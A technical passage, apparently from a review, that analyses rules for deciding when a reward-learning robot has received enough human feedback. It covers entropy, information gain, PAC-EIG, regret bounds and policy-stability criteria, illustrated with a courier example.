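The courier can compute its entropy exactly. A learner with continuous weights has only samples from the posterior, and it needs the posterior density at each of them. Larian and colleagues assume a uniform prior over weight vectors of length 1, which form the surface of a sphere with area A. Write L(w) for the likelihood, the probability of all the feedback so far if the weights are w. Bayes' theorem then gives

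```
H = −(average of log L(w) over the posterior) + log A + log P(feedback)
```

The paper has − log A where this formula has + log A. Before any feedback, L(w) and P(feedback) are both 1, so the entropy must be that of the uniform prior, which is log A, but the published formula gives −log A. The derivation correctly takes the log of the prior density as −log A but doesn't then negate it, although entropy is minus the average log density. The error doesn't affect F, because the same constant enters H, H_max and H_min and cancels in both differences. It would matter to someone who used the entropy on its own or compared tasks with different numbers of features.

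The last term causes more trouble. P(feedback), the marginal likelihood, is the average of L(w) over the *prior*, and the learner has samples only from the posterior. Larian and colleagues estimate it with the harmonic mean:

```
P(feedback)  ≈  1 / (average of 1/L(w) over the posterior samples)
```

This is exact with infinitely many samples. *Harmonic mean estimator*, an online reference page, credits the statistician Radford Neal with recognising in 1994 that the estimator can fail catastrophically because its variance can be very large or infinite. The variance is finite only if the average of 1/L(w) over the prior is finite. It should be finite here, because with weights on a sphere and trajectories of limited length, no reward function makes the feedback impossible. It can still be very large, since 1/L(w) grows exponentially with the number of pieces of feedback that a bad hypothesis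 fails to explain.

The courier example shows how this happens. Suppose the four hypotheses start out equally likely and the householder prefers the path to the road twice. The likelihood of the two answers is between 0.67 and 0.91 under h1, h2 and h3, and about 0.00012 under h4, so the posterior probability of h4 is about 0.00005. Yet h4 contributes exactly a quarter of the true average of 1/L, as each of the other hypotheses does, because its large value of 1/L offsets its low probability. In 95% of runs, a courier that draws 1,000 independent samples will draw no h4 and will estimate the entropy at about 1.99 bits, when the true value is 1.57. In most of the remaining runs, a single sample of h4 adds more than 8 to an average that would otherwise be about 1.3, and the estimate drops to −0.9 bits.

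The courier's designers would notice the mistake because a discrete entropy can't be negative, but they could miss it with continuous weights, where negative values are legitimate. A single sampled reward that fits the feedback badly makes the learner seem *more* certain, so a learner that checks F after every piece of feedback may stop too early. If the outlier turns up during calibration, it becomes H_min and makes the learner seem less certain. With H_min at −0.9, belief B would score 0.58 instead of 0.84, and even a courier that knew the reward for sure would reach only 0.69. An outlier like this might explain why the average scores of Larian and colleagues stayed so low, though long calibration runs could also have kept them low.

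Other estimators avoid the harmonic mean. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) estimates entropy from the distances between neighbouring samples. This worked poorly when the reward had 100 unknown values, so in that case the paper uses the entropy of a normal distribution fitted to the samples. Neighbour distances seem sensible for a handful of weights. The normal distribution is safer in high dimensions, but it ignores the shape of the posterior and treats two tight clusters as one broad one.

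### Certainty that doesn't change the decision

Even a perfect estimate would not solve the courier's original problem. Under belief A, most of the 1.24 bits concern the choice between h1 and h2, which recommend the same route. To get F above 0.8, the courier has to use the householder's occasional mistakes to tell them apart. The best question for this compares the path with the road. If h1 and h2 were the only candidates and equally likely, one answer to it would yield 0.034 bits on average. The courier would need about 20 to 30 answers, and it would almost certainly still take the path afterward.

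Under belief B, the remaining 0.33 bits of entropy all concern h4. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the hypotheses, so it would be the same if h4 were a harmless variant of h1.

It also depends on how the designers divide up the possibilities. Suppose they replace h1 with 16 slightly different versions of itself, all of which favour the path by about the same margin, and divide belief B's 94% evenly among them. The entropy rises from 0.33 to 4.09 bits. The maximum for 19 hypotheses is 4.25 bits, so F falls from 0.84 to 0.04, even though the householder and the risk of taking the path haven't changed. Continuous weights have a similar problem, since the entropy changes when a designer rescales the features or adds one that barely affects behaviour.

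In Larian and colleagues' gridworld, comparisons reduced uncertainty about the reward (entropy) faster than corrections did, but corrections reduced regret faster. They say this is because a few comparisons leave most trajectories unranked, whereas corrections work well when the robot has to reach a goal. They conclude that a learner can find a low-regret policy while still quite uncertain about the reward. For all four types of feedback in their tests, the entropy rule was less accurate than the regret rule at identifying when the learner had received enough.

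Some uncertainty is also impossible to remove with the available feedback. For example, a stop gives no direct evidence about features that the trajectory never encountered. A learner that receives only stops may remain below τ forever, even if its policy has long been good enough. An entropy rule therefore needs a second rule for when to give up.

### Stopping when no question is worth its price

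A learner that chooses its own questions can look at how much the next answer would teach instead of how much it still doesn't know. This is the rule of Bıyık and colleagues. Their robot shows a person two or more trajectories and asks which is best. It picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which one can write as a difference between two uncertainties:

```
gain(question) = H(answer)  −  average over R of H(answer | R)
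```

The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person could hardly answer even knowing their own reward function, for instance because the two trajectories are nearly identical. Subtracting it makes the robot favor questions that the person can answer easily but whose answers it can't predict. An older criterion, volume removal, lacks this second term. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it gives its top score to a question whose options are all the same, so a learner could never use that score to tell that it had run out of useful questions.

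With M posterior samples, the robot computes the gain by treating the samples as the only possible rewards. It averages the predicted answers over them and measures how much each sample's predictions differ from the average. In the experiments, the robot did this for each of 500,000 questions it had generated in advance. The sample size matters for safety here, too. Bıyık and colleagues used 100 samples when they measured how well the robot had learned the weights. A hypothesis with 2% probability is missing from 100 independent samples 13% of the time. If the robot chose its questions using a set without that hypothesis, it would not choose any to test it.

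Every question then gets a cost c, in bits. Besides time and repetition, the cost can reflect how hard the question is to interpret. Theorem 3 of the paper states the rule: the robot should stop if and only if

```
max over questions of [ gain(question) − c(question) ]  <  0
```

This has an advantage over a limit on entropy, because the learner doesn't keep asking when no question can remove the remaining uncertainty. If the courier can ask only for comparisons of two routes, with β at 0.5 as before, its best question under either belief is whether the householder prefers the path or the lawn. The gain is 0.13 bits under belief A and 0.20 under belief B. With a threshold of 0.15 bits, the courier would stop under A, leaving most of that belief's entropy in place, and continue under B, as the regret rule recommends. But this depends on the questions available. If the courier could ask the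 householder directly whether h1 is right, that question would yield almost a full bit under belief A, and the courier would ask it.

### What the proof leaves out

To prove that stopping is optimal, Bıyık and colleagues show that no series of further questions is worth its total cost. They split the information from any such series into what each answer adds to the ones before it. On average, earlier answers cannot increase what a later question will teach, so each question adds no more than it would if the robot asked it now. Even the best question available now costs more than its information is worth, so the same is true of every question in the series and of the series as a whole.

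The argument works for a list of questions the robot fixes in advance. It doesn't cover a robot that decides after each answer what to ask next, or whether to ask at all. The next question may be uninformative on average across all possible first answers, but very informative after one particular answer.

Belief B provides an example. Let every question cost 0.21 bits. The best one, path or lawn, yields 0.199, so the courier should stop according to Theorem 3. Suppose it asks anyway. With a probability of about 90%, the householder prefers the path, and the courier stops, having lost a little. With a probability of about 10%, the householder prefers the lawn. That is a surprise under h1, and it raises the probability of h4 from 0.06 to 0.56. Asking the same question again would now yield 0.72 bits, far more than it costs. The whole plan has an expected net value of

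```
(0.199 − 0.21) + 0.10 × (0.72 − 0.21)  ≈  +0.04 bits
```

so stopping was not optimal, even if bits are all that matters. The error goes in one direction only. When the best question is worth its cost, asking it and then stopping already has a value of at least zero, so the rule never makes the learner ask too much by its own standard. It can make the learner stop too soon, and it does so in just the kind of case where a small remaining doubt would grow after one unexpected answer. Looking two questions ahead would fix this example. The computation grows quickly with each further step, but a robot could do it for the few best questions before it stops for good.

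### The experiment on stopping

Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule with simulated users in four environments: a linear dynamical system, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches past obstacles. The rule needs a penalty for each question, which they set by simulation. For each of 100 simulated users, they found the point where learning had levelled off, meaning that the match between the learned and the true reward weights had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three questions in a row. They then averaged the penalties that would have made the rule stop at those points.

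They ran the rule with that average cost on 100 new simulated users. The robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. Results were similar when every question had the same cost, and when the cost was lower for questions whose two trajectories differ mainly in one feature.

This is good evidence that the greedy rule comes close to the best stopping point for its own objective, despite the gap in the proof. It is weaker evidence that the robot had learned enough, since the experiment didn't measure the regret of its policy when it stopped asking questions. Tuning the penalty for asking questions also requires the true reward weights, which are available only for simulated users. The paper's study with human participants did not test the stopping rule, because every participant answered a fixed number of questions.

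### What a bit is worth

To apply the rule, we have to convert the seconds or annoyance a question causes into bits. That conversion makes sense only if a bit has roughly the same value everywhere, which it doesn't. Suppose the householder can answer direct questions without error, and the courier holds belief A. The question "Is it h1?" yields 0.999 bits, but the courier takes the path whatever the answer. The question "Is it h4?" yields only 0.14 bits, but in the 2% of cases where the answer is yes, the courier switches to the road and earns 9 instead of 0. Asking it therefore avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 per run. A learner that ranks questions by information would ask "Is it h1?" first.

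Decision theorists call this 0.18 the value of information: the expected improvement in the decision that the answer makes possible. It has the same units as the reward, and it recurs every time the robot acts, so one can set it against the cost of asking:

```
ask if   (value of the answer per run) × (expected number of runs)  >  cost of asking
```

Under belief B, the courier declined to ask the householder to compare the path and the lawn, a question expected to yield 0.21 bits. If the householder prefers the lawn, the courier should switch to the road. After allowing for mistaken answers when the path was right, the question is worth 0.38 units of reward per run. Even if answering it takes as much as 5 units of reward from the householder, the gain exceeds that loss within 14 runs. A threshold in bits has no obvious way to account for the number of runs, although a courier that will make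 one delivery should ask less than one that will make a thousand.

This value is hard to compute in realistic tasks. For every possible question and answer, the learner has to update its posterior, find the best policy for the new posterior and evaluate that policy. Bajgar and colleagues considered this approach but rejected it because it requires too much computation. Computing the value one question at a time is also greedy, so the value can be zero for each of two questions that would together change the decision.

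### Measuring information about regret

Bajgar and colleagues also use information gain, but they apply it to a different unknown. Their learner asks an expert for demonstrations and chooses the starting state of each one. It aims for a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ its regret is below ε. This matches the definition of sufficient feedback with α = 1 − δ, except that regret is in raw units.

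They give an example of why the obvious candidate, information about the policy's total regret, fails. In some state the learner can take an action worth 0. Two other actions are worth +50 and −100, but it doesn't know which is which. Choosing between those two at random would earn −25 on average, so it takes the action worth 0. Its regret is then 50, whichever of the other two is the better one. Because the learner is already certain of its regret, no question can give it information about that regret, even though it is making a mistake that one demonstration might correct.

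Their solution is to track regret separately for each state and each alternative action. The immediate regret relative to action a is how much more the learner would earn by taking a now, if it behaved optimally from the next step on. In the example, it is 50 for one alternative and 0 for the other, and the learner is uncertain which is which. A variable E records this regret in three grades:

```
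correct                 if the immediate regret is 0
approximately correct   if it is above 0 but below ε(1 − γ)
not correct             if it is ε(1 − γ) or more
```

The factor 1 − γ is needed because small losses accumulate. A policy that loses less than ε(1 − γ) at every step loses less than ε(1 − γ) × (1 + γ + γ² + ...) = ε in total. The learner then requests the demonstration with the highest expected information gain (EIG) about all these variables together. Bajgar and colleagues call the method PAC-EIG.

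The courier makes a single choice, so nothing accumulates and ε itself is the cut-off. With ε at 0.5 in raw units, the path is correct under both h1 and h2, so the difference between them disappears from E. The uncertainty that counts falls from 1.24 to 0.28 bits under belief A and stays at 0.33 under belief B. The ranking of the direct questions under belief A changes as well:

| Question | Bits about the reward | Bits about E | Expected loss avoided per run |
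|---|---|---|---|
| Is it h1? | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Is it h3? | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Is it h4? | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

PAC-EIG now ranks the useless question last. However, it still scores asking about h3 and asking about h4 equally, although one avoids nine times as much loss as the other. It gives every regret above the cut-off the same grade so, like the VaR, it doesn't account for how bad the bad cases are.

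The learner uses PAC-EIG to choose which question to ask, but it still decides when to stop by checking the PAC condition, in the same way as it would check a limit on the VaR.

Choosing questions by the VaR itself, as Brown and colleagues did earlier, can go wrong in another way. Bajgar and colleagues describe two successive states. In the first, one action earns 2 and the other −2. In the second, one earns 10 and the other −10. The learner doesn't know which action is better in either state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the VaR is 11 starting from the first state and 10 starting from the second, so the learner would ask about the first. The answer would lower the expected regret, averaged over both starting states, only from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas asking about the second would lower it to 1. The high VaR at the first state comes mostly from a choice the learner makes later, which is why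 PAC-EIG uses immediate regret.

### A bound on the number of queries

Bajgar and colleagues prove that a learner using PAC-EIG reaches the PAC condition after a limited number of queries on average. Their proof compares how much there is to learn with the least the learner can learn from a query.

Suppose that no policy meets the condition yet. The learner's current policy then has a regret of at least ε with probability above δ. A regret this large requires an immediate regret of at least ε(1 − γ) in some state. Since there are |S| states, at least one of them has such an immediate regret with probability at least δ/|S|. In this state, some alternative action is substantially better than the learner's with probability at least δ/(|S|(|A| − 1)), where |A| is the number of actions. The learner always takes the action most likely to be optimal, so its choice is optimal with probability at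 least 1/|A|.

These two possibilities predict different behaviour from the expert. If the learner's action is optimal, a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses it at least as often as the alternative. If the alternative is substantially better, the expert chooses the alternative at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) times as often. One observed action therefore carries some information about which is the case. The middle grade of E matters here, because it keeps a gap between "correct" and "not correct". Without it, the two cases could predict almost identical behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues put the minimum gain at

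```
g_min = δ · (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²  /  ( 4 · |A|² · (|A| − 1)³ · |S| )
```

Since E assigns one of three grades to each combination of state, learner's action and alternative action, its initial entropy is at most |S| × |A| × (|A| − 1) × log 3. Until the condition holds, each query reduces the entropy by at least g_min on average, and entropy can't fall below zero. The expected number of queries is therefore at most the initial entropy divided by g_min, which is Theorem 2.

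For 64 states, 4 actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the calculation (in nats, with natural logarithms) goes as follows:

```
β(1 − γ)ε         = 0.02
g_min             = 0.1 × 0.0198² / (4 × 16 × 27 × 64)  ≈  3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰
initial entropy   ≤ 1.0986 × 64 × 4 × 3                 ≈  844
bound             = 844 / (3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰)                 ≈  2.4 × 10¹²
```

That puts the bound at about 2.4 trillion queries. In one of the paper's experiments, a variant of the method met the PAC condition with ε = δ = 0.1 after about 50 queries. That experiment had 100 states, 5 actions and a more reliable expert (β = 4), but putting those numbers into the formula raises the bound to about 9 trillion, so the difference in settings doesn't explain the gap. The proof assumes the worst case at every step, with a single barely informative state and the smallest possible difference in the expert's behaviour.

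The bound establishes that the learner can't get stuck. As long as the PAC condition fails, some query yields information, and PAC-EIG searches for the most informative one. But nobody could use the bound to plan a teaching session, and Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that it is tight. For small ε, halving ε quadruples the bound, as does halving β, and with a completely random expert (β = 0) the bound is infinite. These results assume that the learner knows β and how actions change the state, and that the true reward comes from the learner's prior.

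### The jail and the other gridworlds

The guarantee matters because an earlier method does get stuck. Kweon and colleagues (2023) proposed asking for demonstrations that start where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, as measured by entropy. Bajgar and colleagues built a gridworld with a goal worth +100, three types of obstacle with unknown penalties, and a "jail" that the agent can never leave. All actions in the jail have the same result, so a Boltzmann-rational expert picks among them at random. With five actions, the entropy is log2(5), or 2.32 bits, the highest possible value. A learner using the entropy method therefore asked for a demonstration from the jail every time and learned nothing. When it instead chose queries by information gain about either the reward or the regret, it found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 versions of the task.

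The second term in Bıyık and colleagues' formula prevents this mistake. The expert's actions in the jail are just as unpredictable to someone who knows the reward, so the two terms cancel and the gain is zero. A stopping rule based on action entropy would also fail, because the entropy in the jail stays at 2.32 bits however much the learner knows.

The 50-query result comes from a 10 × 10 gridworld with a random reward in every cell and only two possible starting cells, where the learner asked the expert for a single action in each query. The successful variant of PAC-EIG multiplies the immediate regret in each state by how often the learner's policy visits that state. Its true regret, averaged over 16 random worlds, was zero by about query 50. PAC-EIG without this weighting did no better than information gain about the reward or the VaR method, both of which left more regret than the weighted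 variant. With two starting cells, much of the grid is irrelevant to the policy, and a learner that doesn't account for this asks the expert about cells it will never enter.

On an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the advantage disappeared. Information gain about the reward and about the regret did similarly well on both reward entropy and policy regret, and the VaR method roughly matched them. When every cell matters, most of what the learner finds out about the reward also helps it to act. In such tasks, a stopping rule based on information may be a reasonable substitute for one based on regret, although the experiments didn't test this directly because each ran for 150 queries whether or not the learner had met the PAC condition.

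How the learner estimates the gain may have contributed to the similarity. It groups posterior samples that give the same grades in E and averages the expert's predicted behaviour within each group. The 8 × 8 grid has 256 grades (64 cells with four alternative actions each), and according to the settings that Bajgar and colleagues list, the learner kept only about 250 samples. At first, nearly every sample probably formed its own group. When every sample does, the estimated gain about the regret equals the estimated gain about the reward. Weighting by visits makes groups larger, since cells that the policy never enters all count as correct. Anyone who uses PAC-EIG on a large task can check for this problem by counting the distinct groups. If there are almost as many groups as samples, the learner is in practice still choosing questions for what the answers would reveal about the reward.

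## Stopping when the policy no longer changes

Rules based on regret or information require the learner to track its own uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues compared their regret rule with two that need less computation and depend only on how the learner would act. Under the convergence rule, the learner stops once its MAP policy has stayed the same through p consecutive demonstrations (they tried a patience p of 1 to 5). Under the held-out rule, the learner sets aside every i-th demonstration without learning from it (they tried i from 3 to 7), and stops when its policy chooses the demonstrated action in every held-out state.

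Both rules are appealing because they need at most one best guess at the reward, not a whole posterior. A robot that copies demonstrations directly could use the rules without inferring a reward. Neither rule requires choosing an ε in units of reward, and comparing two policies state by state takes almost no time. Avoiding the posterior helps less if the learner finds its MAP reward by MCMC, as Trinh and colleagues' does, because it already has the samples. With the held-out rule and i = 5, however, the robot learns nothing from a fifth of the householder's demonstrations.

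### Origins in active learning

Trinh and colleagues adapted the two rules from active learning, in which a classifier such as a spam filter picks the examples that a person should label. Stopping when accuracy on a separate test set levels off requires labeling that set, and active learning is meant to reduce labeling. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, notes that a stopping rule based on performance is the first step in the learning loop that needs labels for validation. Researchers therefore looked for signals that need no extra labels.

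Vlachos (2008), in *A Stopping Criterion for Active Learning*, used the classifier's confidence to decide when to stop. Confidence rose while labels added new information, peaked, and then fell as new examples contradicted what the classifier had learned. Since a misleading first batch can produce a false peak, he proposed waiting for a consistent drop, but that drop may never come if the classifier can fit every example.

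Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker (2014), in *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions*, first presented at a conference in 2009, compared each classifier's predictions with those of the one before. They did this on a "stop set" of 2,000 examples that nobody had to label, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
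```

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters when one answer dominates. Two spam filters that each pass 95% of messages at random agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa is 0. Two driving policies that go straight in nearly every state would likewise agree almost everywhere, whatever they had learned to do in the other states.

Their learner stopped once kappa, averaged over the last three pairs of classifiers, reached 0.99. Over 11 text-processing tasks, it used 2,152 labels on average and had an average F-measure (an accuracy score that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 81.7. Labelling everything took 28,509 labels on average and gave about the same F-measure, 81.3. Stopping early lowered the score on some tasks, such as recognising names of DNA in biomedical text, where it was 82.4 instead of 84.3. Their implementation of Vlachos's rule didn't stop until all 56,000 examples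 in one spam collection were labelled. On one web-page task, it stopped after 184 labels with a score of 30, while the kappa rule reached 83.

*Hitting the Target* (Pullar-Strecker et al., 2021) compared 13 stopping rules on nine datasets. The two that track changes in predictions stopped close to where accuracy levelled off. One is the kappa rule, and the other stops as soon as two successive classifiers label the remaining examples identically, which is equivalent to the convergence rule with a patience of 1. An adaptation of Vlachos's idea stopped while accuracy was still rising quickly.

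Levelling off is not always the right time to stop, though. In the paper's example of a mammogram classifier, an error costs $10,742, a label costs $13.60 and the classifier makes 336,000 predictions, so rules that stopped later tended to do better.

Stability rules are still common. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026) estimates how often a system becomes unstable, and stops when its last few estimates (three, in its example) are close enough together. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) recommends a version for people who correct a machine's output, in this case grammatical analyses of medieval Latin. The share of words the annotator had to change levelled off after the fourth of nine rounds, when measured accuracy also began to level off. The annotator had not used this signal to decide when to stop, so this evidence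 is retrospective. A householder could likewise track how often they correct a robot, but a plateau at one correction in every three actions would mean that the robot had stopped improving without becoming good.

### What stable predictions guarantee

Bloodgood and Grothendieck (2015), in *Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions*, proved that if the kappa between two successive classifiers exceeds T, their F-measures on the stop set differ by at most

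```
4(1 − T) / T
```

At T = 0.99 this limit is about 0.04, or 4 points on a scale of 100. The proof assumes the worst case, in which every disagreement favours the same classifier. If 90% of the examples that both classifiers mark as positive really are positive, the limit falls to about 2 points. The result applies to new examples only if the stop set is a large random sample of the kind of examples the classifier will be used on.

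The theorem limits only the change from one classifier to the next. Ten successive changes of 4 points would each be within the limit but could add up to 40 points. Two identical classifiers have a kappa of 1 even if both are wrong about most examples.

Hideaki Ishibashi and Hideitsu Hino derived guarantees that also cover predictions of continuous quantities. In *Stopping criterion for active learning based on deterministic generalization bounds* (2020), they bound how much a new label can change the classifier's expected error on unseen data, and apply a test of randomness to the sequence of bounds to decide when learning has converged. They concede that their setting lacks the property under which the test is known to be reasonably powerful. In *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability* (2021), they replace the test with a threshold. The bound in this paper depends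 on how far the new label moves the posterior and doesn't require independent examples, so it suits a learner that chooses its own questions.

These guarantees still concern change, and they require a posterior. A reward learner that has a posterior can already compute a bound on the regret itself. The experiments suggest that any stability rule should require a minimum number of labels before stopping. They measured later changes relative to the first one, which could be extremely large, so the learner might have stopped before its error had converged. To prevent this, the experiments required at least 10 labels before the learner could stop.

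### How long a run has to be

Suppose the courier's designers extend it to a whole neighbourhood, and its policy contains an error that a demonstration would expose in one state in ten. If each demonstration starts from a state drawn at random, as in Trinh and colleagues' simulations, three in a row miss the error with probability 0.9³, or 0.73. With a patience of 3, the learner would probably stop with the error in place. To bring that probability below 5%, it needs a patience of 29. In general, for an error that a share q of states would expose,

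```
p = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q),  rounded up
```

The same calculation applies to held-out demonstrations. If the policy disagrees with the person in a share q of states, m random held-out demonstrations all agree with it with probability (1 − q)^m. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a run of agreement leaves open:

| Run without a change or disagreement | Highest rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
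|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Ten held-out agreements therefore rule out only disagreement rates above 26%. At i = 5, it takes 50 demonstrations to collect ten agreements and 295 to collect 59. Trinh and colleagues' held-out rule sets no minimum number of agreements, so a learner could stop after the fifth demonstration, based on a single match.

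The 5% also applies to just one error. If a learner with a patience of 29 has to find and fix five such errors one after another, it could stop too early at each one, and the overall probability that it does so is about 21%.

### Agreement counts every state alike

A spam filter's mistake on one message doesn't affect which message arrives next, but a robot's action in one state determines where it goes from there. The regret of a policy is

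```
regret = 1/(1 − γ) × sum over all states s of  d(s) × loss(s)
```

Here d(s) is the share of time the learner's policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted. The loss is how much worse the policy's action in s is than the best action, assuming it acts optimally afterward. Agreement measures neither, so a policy can disagree with the householder in 40 rooms that the robot never enters and still have zero regret.

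The opposite case is more dangerous. In a building with 100 cells where every route passes through one doorway, a policy could be right everywhere except in the doorway, where it turns back. It would agree with the householder in 99% of states but never deliver a parcel. Even with a patience of 29, random single-state demonstrations miss the doorway 75% of the time. A demonstration of one complete route would include it.

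The formula also shows that a short run of agreement gives only a weak guarantee. Suppose the test states are drawn from d(s), so the disagreement rate is weighted by how often the robot visits each state. If the rate is at most 26% and γ is 0.9, regret is at most 0.26/0.1 = 2.6 times the loss from the worst single mistake, which is a worthless guarantee if that mistake is walking through the toddler's play area.

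### Equally good actions and human mistakes

Exact agreement can also be too strict. In an empty grid of 5 × 5 cells with the goal in a corner, 16 of the 24 other cells have two equally good actions. If the householder picks between them at random, a perfect policy matches a demonstration in a randomly chosen cell two-thirds of the time, and matches ten in a row less than 2% of the time. The convergence rule has a related problem, because a tiny change in the estimated reward can change which of two nearly equal actions the policy chooses. The count then starts again even though the policy is about as good as before.

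One remedy is to count a held-out demonstration as a match if the demonstrated action is almost as good as the policy's own under the learned reward. For the convergence rule, the learner can check whether its old policy would lose more than a small amount under the new reward. Both remedies bring back a threshold in reward units, which should be normalised, and both rely on the learned reward to identify ties correctly. If the learned reward wrongly rates the lawn and the path as equally good, the demonstrations of a householder who always takes the path will count as matches even when the policy crosses the lawn.

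People also make mistakes. In Trinh and colleagues' user study, 14% of the demonstrations in a gridworld were suboptimal. At that rate, ten held-out demonstrations have only a 22% chance of containing no mistakes, and a mistaken demonstration stays in the held-out set until the learner learns to make the same mistake. A perfect policy is therefore less likely to pass as the set grows.

Allowing some disagreement helps. One mismatch in 46 demonstrations, or two in 61, rules out a disagreement rate above 10% just as well as none in 29, if the designers set the number of demonstrations and allowed mismatches beforehand. But if the householder errs 14% of the time, even a perfect policy will disagree with about 14% of their demonstrations, so no test of this kind can confirm a rate of 10% or less.

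### Patience as a statistical test

Patience is well justified when the run is long enough and the feedback is of the right kind. Suppose the system draws states at random from those the robot will meet, the householder shows the right action in each, and the policy stays fixed throughout. A policy that is wrong in more than 10% of such states has less than a 5% chance of matching 29 demonstrations in a row. A learner that sets the number at 29 in advance and matches every demonstration can therefore reject an error rate above 10% at the usual 5% significance level.

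This argument does not require a prior, a value of β or a list of candidate rewards. If the householder fits none of h1 to h4, the courier could satisfy the regret rule and still fail this test, so the test is a useful check on the regret rule.

The convergence rule as usually stated differs slightly from this test, because it checks whether the policy changed, and feedback can contradict a policy without changing it. Suppose the courier holds belief A and the householder now says they prefer the lawn to the path. With β at 0.5, the probabilities of h1 to h4 change from 0.48, 0.48, 0.02 and 0.02 to 0.38, 0.09, 0.21 and 0.32. h1 is still the most probable hypothesis, so the policy is still the path and the patience count goes up by one, even though the probability that the path is the wrong route has risen from 4% to 53%.

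It is safer to compare each new demonstration with the current policy before learning from it, and to restart the count whenever they disagree or the policy changes. This also avoids setting demonstrations aside. One of the rules that Pullar-Strecker and colleagues tested similarly checks a classifier's accuracy on each new batch of labels before training on it. The rule stopped erratically with support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. One problem with such a check is that active learning selects examples the classifier is unsure about, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to overall accuracy. A learner that chooses its own questions therefore needs some random ones for the test, which will usually teach it less than those it chooses.

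The test is unreliable when a teacher repeats similar examples, even if every answer is honest. Suppose the courier starts with four equally likely hypotheses and the householder says four times that they prefer the path to the road. The first answer makes the path the best policy, and the next three leave it unchanged, so a courier with a patience of 3 stops. But h3, under which the householder would rather the courier crossed the lawn, still has a probability of 32%. If h3 is true, the householder gives these four answers 60% of the time. If one comparison of the path and the lawn replaced the last three answers, and the householder preferred the path, the probability of h3 would fall to 16%.

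Trinh and colleagues likewise note that a policy learned from demonstrations may have converged only because consecutive demonstrations conveyed similar information. The formula (1 − q)^p assumes that every demonstration is a new chance to expose the error. If the householder always starts at the front gate, the demonstrations will never expose an error that shows up only at the back gate, and raising the patience from 1 to 1,000 will not help.

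The householder can still teach in whatever order comes naturally, as long as the system chooses the cases for the final run. The system can draw states from trials of the robot's current policy, so that the states match d(s), and ask for one action in each. Ruling out an error rate above 10% takes at least 29 answers, and ruling out a rate above 5% takes at least 59.

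## How the criteria compare in experiments

Two studies have compared these rules in experiments. Trinh and colleagues compared the regret rule with the convergence and held-out rules, using only demonstrations, and suggested that future work should also try posterior entropy. Larian, Belsare and colleagues tested posterior entropy too, and added three other types of feedback: comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

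Both studies score a rule by its F1. A true positive (TP) is a declaration of sufficiency when the true regret is at most ε. A false positive (FP) is a premature stop, and a false negative (FN) is a needless request:

```
F1 = TP / ( TP + (FP + FN)/2 )
```

A perfect rule has an F1 score of 1, and a rule that never makes a correct declaration has a score of 0. Researchers can compute F1 in simulation because they chose the true reward function.

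### Three rules on four simulated tasks

Trinh and colleagues used two tasks with discrete states and two with continuous ones. The discrete tasks were a gridworld, in which each cell has one of four features, and a driving task on a looped road with traffic and an off-road strip on either side. The continuous tasks were Lunar Lander, in which the learner must land a spacecraft, and Lavaworld, in which a robot must reach a goal smoothly while avoiding a randomly placed pit of lava. They tested all three rules on the same randomly generated versions of each task. The simulated demonstrator started from a random state and showed one optimal action in the discrete tasks or a whole optimal trajectory in the continuous ones.

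They ran the regret rule at α = 0.95 with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. For each of the other two rules they tried five settings, then kept the two that gave the best balance between F1 and the number of demonstrations. The regret rule compared with its rivals as follows:

| | Against convergence | Against held-out agreement |
|---|---|---|
| F1, discrete tasks | Higher | No significant difference |
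| F1, continuous tasks | Higher | No significant difference |
| Demonstrations, discrete tasks | More (median difference 12%) | Fewer |
| Demonstrations, continuous tasks | Fewer | Fewer |

These conclusions come from Kruskal-Wallis tests, which compare groups by rank and don't assume normally distributed data, followed by Dunn's tests on each pair of rules. For F1, the p-value was close to 0 in the comparison with convergence and close to 1 in the comparison with held-out agreement.

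The result is clearest in the continuous tasks, where the regret rule made fewer mistakes than convergence and needed fewer demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues think this is because a continuous task leaves more doubt about the reward, so the most probable reward function keeps shifting and the policy seldom stays the same for long. Compared with held-out agreement, the regret rule saves the human time. In the discrete tasks, its F1 was near 1.00 at every threshold, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations.

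The result for convergence in the discrete tasks is harder to interpret, because that rule used fewer demonstrations and was wrong more often. Its patience was also at most 5, and a run of five random demonstrations without a change rules out only error rates above 45%. The experiment therefore shows, as expected, that a short patience is unreliable, but it does not show how well a patience of 20 or 30 would work. A fairer test would raise the patience until both rules used the same number of demonstrations, then compare how often each stopped too early.

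The regret rule also needed many demonstrations in the discrete tasks. Trinh and colleagues describe its requirement as similar to that of the second definition of sufficiency, improvement over a baseline, under which the robot needed demonstrations in 67% of all states. On a grid of 25 cells, that would be about 17 cells. A robot that has seen the right action in two-thirds of the states has much less left to infer than one in a realistic task. In the continuous tasks, about six trajectories were enough.

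A separate experiment tested the bound on 5 × 5 grids with α at 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The bound was at least as high as the true regret in almost all cases, as it should be. The average bound came close to zero within five or six demonstrations, which is less than a quarter of the number of cells. The share was larger in the main experiment, presumably because of the driving task or harder grids.

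### Mistakes, active queries and baselines

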